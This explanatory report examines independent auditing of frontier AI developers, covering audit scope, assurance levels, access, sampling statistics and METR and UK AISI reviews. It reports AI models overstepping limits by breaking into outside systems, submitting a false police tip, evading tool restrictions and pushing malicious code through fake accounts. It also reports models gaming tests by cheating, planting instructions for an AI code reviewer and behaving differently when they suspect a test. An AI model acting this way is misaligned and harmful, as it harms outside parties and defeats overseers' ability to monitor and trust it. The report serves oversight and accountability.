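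Checking a published result does not reveal selective reporting. If a company published only its best result, an auditor who reran that test set might confirm it exactly. Fully sceptical customers would assume that the company had run other tests with worse results, which would be unfair to a company that had run only one. To tell the two companies apart, customers would need someone to check the complete list of tests.

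In AI, customers can rarely check either the number or the list. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public has no independent way to tell a company with excellent safety practices from a mediocre one. They have a stake in the argument because they support a bill that would license outside verifiers. However, the Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion about its own evidence.

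The disclosure scores fit this weaker version of the theory fairly well. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most open companies in the transparency index, sell mainly to other businesses, which can ask questions before signing a contract. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a very high one. The developer who told Reuel and colleagues that companies stay silent to avoid looking bad evidently didn't expect readers to treat silence as a bad sign, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted they would.

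### When companies publish bad news

Companies do sometimes publish facts that damage them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Anthropic then searched its records and reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it to them. Freedman and Hadfield give both companies credit, but argue that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is probably too strong in OpenAI's case, since Hugging Face's security team had independently noticed suspicious activity.

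Anthropic's first account was incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which the company published in September, explains that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set it should have included. Employees found that set in August while preparing files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company had already admitted to three break-ins, so it probably wasn't trying to hide a fourth, but it might not have looked again so soon if an outsider hadn't been about to read the files.

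In October the company also published less serious cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. A system card can't cover what a model does months after its release, and Anthropic said it was publishing reports like this one in addition to its system cards and risk reports.

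This is good evidence against the view that companies publish only what flatters them, but weaker evidence that they publish everything important. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It withheld the organisations' names and gave less detail than usual, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those reasons are sensible, but readers can't check Anthropic's judgment without the missing details. Anthropic had also notified every agency involved and briefed the White House, so by then it had little reason to expect the cases to stay secret.

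One of the agencies identified itself. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a tip there indicating that it might have information about a killing. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, two days before it published its report. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam.

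*Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the police's complaint that nobody had informed them for months. According to The Business Times, they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay was 81 days, counted from the day Claude sent the form. It did no harm in this case because the site never forwarded the tip to the police. If a detective had received it, Anthropic would not have warned the police until October that an AI model had made it up.

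## How an independent audit is carried out

An independent audit begins with a contract that sets out what the auditor will examine, what criteria they will use, what access they will have, and who controls the report. The auditor has to negotiate these terms in advance, usually with the company that pays the fee, whereas managers running a self-review can change them along the way without telling anyone. Bad contract terms can undermine the audit from the start.

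### Scope and criteria

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as a rigorous outside check with "deep, secure access to non-public information". The auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its products and conduct meet the relevant standards. For example, an auditor should object if a company keeps its model weights on an ordinary office server, even if the company reports this truthfully.

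One proposal would have audits cover the whole organisation and four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files; theft of or tampering with models or data; and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence. Auditors would examine the company's models, products, governance and computing hardware. Hardware matters because a company that can't account for its computing power may be running a model the auditor doesn't know about. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the most expansive scope in the literature.

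An audit can be accurate and still achieve little if its scope is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to cover too little to change what employers do. Scope also limited the outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the investigators had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected.

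Audit criteria can come from laws, technical standards, good industry practice and the company's own policies. A company reviewing itself can choose a pass mark after seeing the score. To prevent this in an audit, Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors record their questions, measures and pass marks before testing. But they found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to use, so auditors have to write many of their own. A company may then push for criteria it already meets.

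### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The costs are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system through a programming interface, a few internal documents, key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Policies that exist only on paper; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
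| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models and training data, with authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion |
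| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest practical difference is between the first two levels. At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on the company's claims about what it can't test, and Brundage and colleagues admit that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other industries. If a company had tested its product on ten test sets and published only the best score, an AAL-1 auditor might well confirm that score. An AAL-2 auditor can rerun some of the company's tests and read samples of its logs, so it has a fair chance of finding the nine unpublished scores.

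AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-4 might one day be needed to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by mid-year with some investment. They thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready during 2027, but were very unsure.

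The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practices among the association's member companies, gives outsiders a much smaller role. They can confirm a company's own tests, try different methods to see whether the conclusions hold up, or supply expertise and staff that the company lacks. The Forum explicitly excludes broader auditing and compliance with regulations. It concentrates on severe dangers such as biological weapons, and lets developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. A company could follow this account closely without any outsider checking how its chatbot answers suicidal users, or whether managers ignored a warning. Supplying extra staff is also help with a self-review, not an audit. However, the Forum was mostly describing what companies already did, while Brundage and colleagues were describing what they would like companies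 to do.

### What each grade of access can verify

| Access | What the auditor can do | Claims the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Use the product as a customer does | Whether the product on sale can behave in a certain way |
| Programming interface (API) | Send thousands of messages to several versions, sometimes with safety filters off | Test scores, and how much the filters contribute to them |
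| Model weights and internal calculations | Study how the model reaches its answers, or retrain it | Whether the model underperforms on purpose; what it could do without its safety training |
| Internal records and staff | Read logs and decision records, and question employees | Whether the company reported all its tests and followed its own rules |

How much an auditor gains from more access depends on the claim being tested. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see. For estimating how differently a model treated two groups of people, more queries and larger networks helped most, and seeing inside the model added little. The group difference is a difference between average answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone.

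In a second experiment, a simulated developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to another query. Networks that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, no matter how many they saw. Access to the model's internal calculations helped, because these are harder to match to the wrong query.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the networks by the chance that they would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. Access to more layers added almost nothing. The average fell to 0.67, even with full access, on kinds of lies that the networks hadn't trained on, so an auditor shouldn't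 rely much on a lie detector that has passed only its developer's tests.

The first two experiments used tiny models with five inputs, so the numbers don't carry over to commercial chatbots, though the general result probably does. A company that won't open up its model could reasonably offer a fairness auditor more queries instead, but extra queries wouldn't help an auditor who suspects the company is faking the answers.

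### Confidentiality and security

Companies object that auditors could leak trade secrets, or that thieves could steal model weights through an auditor's account. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators work at the company's offices with access similar to an employee's. The company can then provide the computers, keep the work in a locked room, log what evaluators open and screen what they take away. Remote access to the same material would mean sending passwords and data over the internet. The contract can also bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a time, just as US law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they have examined. Many AI employees can move straight to a competitor, so a visiting auditor may pose less risk than they do.

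Brundage and colleagues add that a company could divide sensitive material among several auditors, so that none sees everything. Cryptography may eventually let a company prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a system that keeps both the model and the test questions secret, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

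A second objection is that auditors might find something embarrassing or illegal. Their notes could also end up in court. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and a duty to warn the company of any legal demand for the notes, but say that companies will largely have to accept this risk. They are right, since an audit that couldn't embarrass the company would be worth little. They also mention the option of a clause that lets a company withdraw before publication. This seems a bad idea, because companies could use it to publish only the audits that went well.

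Audits also take up the time of engineers, lawyers and security staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would save some of it.

### Documents, interviews and tests

The auditor usually starts with documents. To check a claim that a chatbot answers suicidal users safely in 99% of cases, the auditor would ask for a list of every test the company ran and compare it with the computer logs. Managers doing a self-review could look at the same records, but they may not want to find an unreported failure. The audit can fail at this step if the company chooses which records to hand over. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw random samples of logs, offer employees a protected way to report omissions, and assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

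Interviews show whether people follow the written procedures. An auditor might ask an engineer to name who approved the last release and explain what would have stopped it. Employees may be more open with an outsider than with their own managers, especially in informal conversation, according to Charnock and colleagues. Employees will be less open if a manager picks the interviewees or sits in.

Next, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests. The Frontier Model Forum reports that repeat tests often uncover mistakes in the original set-up, or scores that depend on small changes in wording. A repeat test might have caught the error in OpenAI's HealthBench scores before publication. Exact repetition is expensive and sometimes impossible, because models can answer the same question differently each time.

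The auditor also has to check whether the test measures the right thing, because repeating a flawed test only reproduces the flawed result. For example, a model might do well on a biology quiz because it knows a lot of microbiology, without being able to help anyone make a weapon. The auditor can find this problem by reading the test's design, but has to run the test to find programming errors.

Finally, the auditor writes new tests. The company's engineers may have spent months improving the product's scores on the old ones, so new questions give a better idea of how it handles unexpected situations. The new questions are useful only while they stay secret. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to look at them, keep them or train on them, and suggest that auditors hide marked data among them to detect cheating later. The auditor must also confirm that the tested version is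 the one customers use.

### What 300 tests without a failure show

Suppose the auditor draws 300 conversations at random from the chatbot's logs and finds no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. At any higher failure rate, a sample of 300 would contain no failures less than 5% of the time. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%, which allows for up to about 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

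The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 tests are too few to show that. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so 3,000 tests without a failure would lower it to 1,000 failures in a million, and 30,000 would lower it to 100 in a million. The calculation also assumes that the graders recognise every failure, and the limit doubles if they miss half.

An auditor can learn very little about rare conversations from a random sample of all conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 involves a suicidal user, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none. The auditor should instead draw 300 conversations at random from those that involve suicidal users. If there are no failures in that sample, the 1% limit applies to all conversations involving suicidal users.

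An auditor who uses hand-picked prompts can't set a limit on the failure rate, because nobody knows how the prompts relate to what users write. Suppose a fifth of a chatbot's conversations are in Spanish and the rest are in English, and it fails in 10% of the Spanish ones and none of the English ones. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but a tester who writes only English prompts will find no failures, whether they write 300 prompts or 30,000. Prompts designed to be difficult can mislead in the other direction by producing far more failures than ordinary use does.

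Outsiders have no list of real conversations to sample from, which is a strong argument for giving auditors inside access. The auditor should draw the sample, because the company could leave out awkward cases. Names and other private details should be removed from the sampled conversations.

### Corrections, opinion and public summary

The company sees a draft and can point out factual errors or supply missing evidence. This is fair and makes the report more accurate, but it also lets the company press for softer wording. In a self-review, the company can rewrite anything it likes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record the company's objections and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. Charnock and colleagues would let the company black out sensitive details, but the auditor would control the text and say whether the missing parts affect the conclusions.

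The auditor then gives an opinion and states the scope, the assurance level and the reasons for it. Brundage and colleagues offer this as a typical AAL-1 conclusion from a three-week test: "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Three weeks of testing could easily miss a way to make the system help with such attacks, but careless readers may take the conclusion to mean that it can't.

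Proposals differ on who should get the full report. Brundage and colleagues would send it to the company's board and senior managers, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, which the company could write if the auditor confirmed it was fair. Charnock and colleagues want auditors to publish detailed reports themselves at least every quarter, including any recommendations the company hasn't yet dealt with. Their version is better for outside readers, who can't judge an auditor's opinion without seeing some of the evidence.

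An audit also needs a follow-up, because a company can announce a fix that doesn't work. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends recording each problem, the action required and the evidence that would show it has been solved, then testing again after the company makes the correction.

### Why audit findings expire

An audit describes a product as it was during the audit. If a company changes its chatbot every month and the audit takes three months, then when the report comes out, the chatbot will be about three versions ahead of the one the auditors started with.

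*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how long audit results last. In September 2025, four language models had to decide how much to invest in a start-up, based on descriptions that were identical except for the founder's name, gender and university. A year later, two of the models had been retired and a third was no longer available through the same service. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, still had the same name, but its biases had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for founders with French names over those with white American names had disappeared.

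Neither of those changes is conclusive on its own, because the test used only 36 names. Taken together, though, the nine effects Facchini measured had changed by more than chance would easily explain. The preference for elite universities appeared in every model, old and new, so the 2025 audit was still useful for anticipating the kind of bias, though no longer reliable for estimating the amount.

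Customers may get little notice when a provider retires or replaces a model. Facchini found that AI providers promised zero to six months' notice before retiring a model, and that OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months' notice for a model despite a stated policy of six. Google kept one model's name but began sending requests for it to a newer model. Yet an employer in New York City can rely on an audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

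### Continuous auditing

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would examine slow-moving areas such as governance once or twice a year, with extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Software would monitor the live product continuously. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level after an important change, although nobody has yet agreed which changes count as important. Facchini also wants every answer from a model to come with a record of the exact version that produced it, so that auditors can notice a change without searching the provider's website.

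A monitoring system might check 300 random conversations a day and raise an alarm when it finds too many failures. If the normal failure rate is 0.1% and a single failure sets off the alarm, there will be a false alarm on about 26% of days, and staff will soon start to ignore it. If the alarm requires three failures, there will be a false alarm only about once in 280 days. If the failure rate then rises to 1%, the chance of an alarm is 58% on any given day and 92% within three days. That is much faster than an annual audit, but a busy chatbot could give thousands of bad answers in the meantime.

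*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers continuous auditing by a company's own audit department. Continuous auditing finds problems sooner and spares employees repeated requests for records, but it is expensive to build and needs skills that many audit teams lack. The monitoring software also needs checking, as does any software that checks it. An independent auditor could partly address this by secretly adding known failures to the conversations being monitored and checking whether the software flags them.

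## What outside examiners have found at AI companies

Outsiders have mostly examined frontier developers one report, one model or one incident at a time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done much of this work. The terms of its reviews have varied widely. METR has sometimes read confidential drafts, and companies have sometimes kept the right to block publication.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

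In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk, the danger that its models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its reviewers had read both redacted and unredacted drafts, so they could also judge whether Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions.

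METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the same kind of report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic supplied an unredacted report dated 11 February and a revised version on 3 March. METR published a separate review of each version, with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the first review because it covered the report as originally received.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It disagreed most about Anthropic's alignment tests. METR thought the model's ability to recognise tests might have distorted the results. It also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that nobody has when deciding whether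 to release a model.

METR's suspicion was justified. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. This was the break-in that Anthropic overlooked until August. METR could hardly have found it in February by checking Anthropic's arguments, because Anthropic didn't know about it, but a search of the test logs might have revealed it.

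A later review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. The reviewers saw only the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The company's comments led to minor changes in the review but no new conclusions. The veto power still matters because reviewers may avoid criticisms they expect a company to block, and the public might never learn of a vetoed review.

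### The review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two models whose weights anyone can download. Attackers can retrain such models to remove their refusals, and OpenAI acknowledged in the model card that it could not add safeguards or withdraw access after release. So before the release, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that it still fell short of the company's High threshold.

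OpenAI asked METR and other outside experts to check the method of its retraining experiments. The experts received an early draft of OpenAI's paper on the experiments, with preliminary results. According to its October 2025 review, METR considered only whether the experiments were a good test of the danger, not the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI adopted some of the experts' recommendations and listed others that it had rejected.

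This was a good time for OpenAI to ask for advice, because it could still change its experiments but could not recall the model after releasing it. However, approving a method does not confirm its results.

### Why the 2025 exchange between rivals was not an audit

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and in August both published their findings. Each company ran its own tests on the other's models through an API, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more mistakes. By the time the results came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5,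 which it said improved on several of the weaknesses.

The exchange was an outside test with unusually generous access, but not an independent audit. Neither company checked the other's records or judged its claims against agreed criteria. They were also competitors writing about each other at the same time, so either could gain from finding faults in the other's product, or from being lenient in the hope of lenient treatment. The exchange was still useful because each company's tests included situations the other might not have thought of.

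### METR's tests of new models

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on a scoring rule. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete about half the time. The model sometimes cheated, and eWeek reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the higher figure. METR disclosed both numbers, whereas a company testing its own model could have published only the one that suited it.

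For its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran only a few tests of its own. This would probably count as AAL-1 at most on the AI Assurance Levels scale. In its November 2026 evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results but judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate AI research and development. METR had reached these conclusions by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before publication. In the meantime, it had carried out a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that assessment.

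| METR's work | Evidence | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | API access to two versions, the model's unedited reasoning, answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve it |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview, ten business days of API access | Anthropic could edit it; METR approved the final text |
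| Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Work inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | No veto |

The last arrangement is the most promising. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR has six evaluators at the company. Anthropic has separately agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its models' break-ins, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

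METR was meant to spend two days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after the first data proved inadequate. METR also reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents had gaps. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring.

### Two accounts of one attack

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find protected data in a simulated computer network. After permitted methods failed, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test, and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept the code. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5, and found no resulting harm.

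In October, UK AISI and Anthropic published longer analyses on the same day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer models were much less aggressive. Both also found signs of motivated reasoning, in which the model explained away evidence that its targets were real.

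UK AISI's main contribution was a set of experiments, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the transcript from just before the model submitted the malicious code and condensed it into a summary, as happens routinely in long tasks. They then edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person. In some runs they let the model continue in a simulation, and in others they asked it about the maintainer.

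With about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 31%). A self-review that only asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable would usually have got a reassuring answer.

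Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or fewer. The original test was too small to support this comparison, because five of its seven models shared only 44 runs, or about nine each. A model with no failures in nine runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 28%.

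Anthropic gave more detail about the other eight runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed the evaluation computer's password in six of them. In five, it anticipated that an AI would review its code and tried to plant instructions for the reviewer.

Anthropic controls the training, so it can also investigate causes that UK AISI can't. For *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating can lead a model to cause harm to finish a task, but it doesn't prove that this happened with Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues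 suspected a similar cause but lacked the training information needed to test it.

Neither organisation could tell why the newer models attacked less. Anthropic suggested that better alignment training may have helped, while UK AISI couldn't rule out that the models had recognised the test. UK AISI also relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour.

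Both organisations also had their own work to defend. Anthropic had made the model, and UK AISI had designed a test that had open internet access but no live monitoring built for the test. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions ruled out the intended solution. UK AISI admitted these faults and is sharing the transcripts with METR for a separate review.

In response to the incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute tightened internet controls and introduced live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October. Anthropic responded by asking outside testers to block internet access by default, confirm that each task is solvable and tell the model what is out of scope.

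Outside testing remained voluntary, however. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September without giving it to the institute, the first time it had done so. The pause in cyber testing may partly explain this, but UK AISI still tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month, entirely in simulation (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

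### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Companies choose their own tests, so readers can rarely compare one system card with another. Gray Swan, a security start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how models from several companies behave in the same tests. Across 25 scenarios, these were some of the rates at which AI agents cheated:

| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
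|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between Google's two models is far larger than the gap between its better model and OpenAI's, so a customer can't infer how a model behaves from which company made it. The results also don't show which models are safer overall. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had the second-highest attack rate in UK AISI's simulations, which tested a different kind of misconduct.

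Gray Swan has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security testing and benefits when people worry about unsafe agents. OpenAI, whose model came first, has also used it as an outside tester. This is a good reason for someone else to rerun a sample of the tests, though it doesn't show that the results are biased.

### Models that recognise tests

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between a model suspecting that its surroundings are simulated and suspecting that someone is testing its alignment. A model that thinks its targets are fake may attack more readily, so a test can overstate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% might be too high. A model that suspects an alignment test can behave better than usual, which would make the test understate the danger.

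The possibility of being in an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the newer Claude models. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes another test, in which this possibility came up in 96% of cases with a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

This can make a large test nearly useless. Suppose an auditor runs 100 scenarios and sees no misconduct. Normally, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the misconduct rate in such scenarios is at most about 3%. But if the model suspects a test in 96 of the runs, and always behaves well when it does, only the other four runs show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper limit on its misconduct rate in unsuspected tests is then 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may behave just as it would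 have otherwise.

Companies face the same problem in their self-reviews. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts from its automated behaviour tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic got these figures by examining the models' internal calculations. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers need that estimate to know how much to discount a good score.

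An auditor with inside access can partly avoid the problem by reading logs of real use, which nobody staged. Järviniemi and colleagues report that some models write that they are in a simulation even during real use. That reasoning could mislead an auditor or a program that monitors the logs. Anthropic concluded that its monitoring program would probably have missed an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because the model's false reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

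## Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who wants to read a company's logs needs the company's permission. The company usually also chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again, and it may have the right to cut parts of what the auditor publishes. These arrangements give the auditor an incentive to be lenient, even if nobody asks for it.

Suppose an audit firm expects to earn $500,000 from a client over the next five years and would lose all of it by giving an unfavorable opinion. If a false favorable opinion has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $2 million, the expected penalty is only $100,000, so the firm makes more money by being lenient. In general, honesty is more profitable when *pL* > *V*, where *p* is the chance of exposure, *L* is the resulting loss and *V* is the value of the client's future business. In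 this example, *p* would have to be above 25%.

Few auditors are this calculating, but auditors can be biased without being corrupt. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues ran a field experiment to see what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays the auditor.

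### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory hired a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure its pollution and report to the state regulator. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could bar firms that filed false reports, and didn't let any firm audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

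The experiment covered all 473 factories in the relevant class around Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, a randomly chosen half of them had to use a new system.

| | Ordinary audits (240 factories) | Reformed audits (233 factories) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | By the factory | At random |
| Fee | Paid by the factory, about 24,000 rupees | Paid from a central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Rechecks | None that auditors knew of | Unannounced, for 20% of readings |
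| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically within two weeks of the auditor's visit. Near the end of the second year, they also rechecked some of the factories that had ordinary audits.

In ordinary audits, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, but only 56% of the rechecks were. So auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. For airborne particles, 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the rechecks. Honest measurements would not have bunched there, so auditors were probably making up numbers that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

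The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, or 23 percentage points. Better auditors can't explain the whole improvement, because some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. Some cheating continued. Auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the rechecks found only 14% there.

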